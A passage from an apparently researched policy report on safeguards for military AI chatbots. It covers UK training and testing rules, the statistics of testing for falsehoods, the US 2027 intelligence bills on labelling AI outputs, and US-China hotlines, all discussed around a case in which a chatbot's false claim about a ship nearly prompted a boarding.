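The UK Ministry of Defence wants training to cover a system's limits and help users decide how far to trust it, including in unusual situations that put the user and the AI under strain. Trainers could plant false claims in analysts' practice reports and reveal them immediately afterwards, since quick feedback helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers in the Wharton experiments. They should do this on a separate network, because the 1979 alarm began when a simulated attack reached the live system, and a planted claim about a ship could reach one too.

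Training might have led the analyst in the ship case to open the intercepts, but there is no way to know. Hart and Goldwater doubted that checklists could cover every scenario and questioned whether officers were learning to balance checklists with their own judgment.

Testing can show which jobs to keep away from a chatbot. JSP 936 requires performance targets for the setting in which people will use the AI, and stronger evidence where failure would do more harm. Strong evidence takes a lot of work. Suppose officials want to show that a chatbot produces a serious falsehood in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 answers would be:

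0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testers who check 3,000 answers and find no serious falsehoods can be fairly confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At ten minutes per answer, this takes 500 hours. They would have to repeat much of this work for each new model, and Hegseth wants new models to reach the troops within 30 days of release. A team of ten could finish in less than two weeks, so proper testing is possible within the deadline if somebody provides the team.

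Tests on realistic intercepts might have shown that the ship analyst's chatbot was poor at inferring what cargo was for. Officials could then have banned that use or added a warning, though no test would have identified the false sentence itself.

British officials admit that their rules are not fully in place. In 2024 they described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Under later guidance from the ministry, organisations must manage AI risks throughout a system's life, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

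### The intelligence bills for 2027

Congress has begun to consider similar safeguards. The Senate's intelligence committee approved its annual intelligence bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Under the bill, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the director of national intelligence would have to require labels on AI outputs that help to develop or inform lethal targeting, review how agencies use AI in such targeting, and tell Congress about new uses of AI before they begin. The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer would review the agencies' policies for labelling information that AI has generated or changed.

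The labelling rule would probably not have covered the ship report, because the purpose of a boarding is to search a ship, not to kill anyone on it. The general review of labels comes closer to covering it. Another section fits the case well, though it would not fund any new check. It orders research into how the agencies' use of AI could contribute to "inadvertent escalation", a conflict that grows without anyone intending it.

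The bill would also write Directive 203's standards for analysis into law. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not then waive them, because it can waive only requirements that are not set by statute. But the bill governs intelligence agencies, and an analyst at a special operations headquarters may not work for one. A rule for military commands would fit more naturally in the annual defence bill.

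The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version on 20 July. It would write the position of chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies into law and give their inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). It would also increase funding for access to the most advanced AI models, ExecutiveGov reports, so analysts could have more AI-written material to check. Both committees had approved their bills by August, but the House and Senate must pass the same text before it can become law.

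### Talking to China

If every other safeguard fails, talking to the Chinese government might still prevent a boarding or limit its consequences. Before the boarding, American officials could ask what the ship is carrying. A denial would prove little, because a government secretly shipping nuclear parts would deny it too, and in 1993 the United States did not believe China's truthful denials about the *Yinhe*. Talks could still lead to an inspection in port, as they eventually did in that case. However, asking gives a guilty crew time to hide or dump the cargo, so a navy might refuse to ask even when its evidence is weak.

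The United States and China have held talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement and have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Such channels help only if both sides use them, and China has several times declined to. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts that November. In November 2025 Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, said that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up channels to calm any problems that arose.

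None of the public accounts of the ship case mentions a call to Beijing. If troops had boarded, the first American explanation would have mattered a great deal. China never accepted that the Belgrade bombing was an accident, and it might have found it even harder to believe that a chatbot had made a mistake. With saved prompts and source links, officials could have found out within hours what had gone wrong and avoided giving China an explanation they would later have to withdraw.

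Silence about a false alarm can also do harm. After the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, the Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors, although the United States had not attacked anyone. If the United States had privately explained the error to China soon after cancelling the boarding, it would have revealed that American forces had been preparing to board a Chinese ship, but China would have heard about the error months before CNN reported it.
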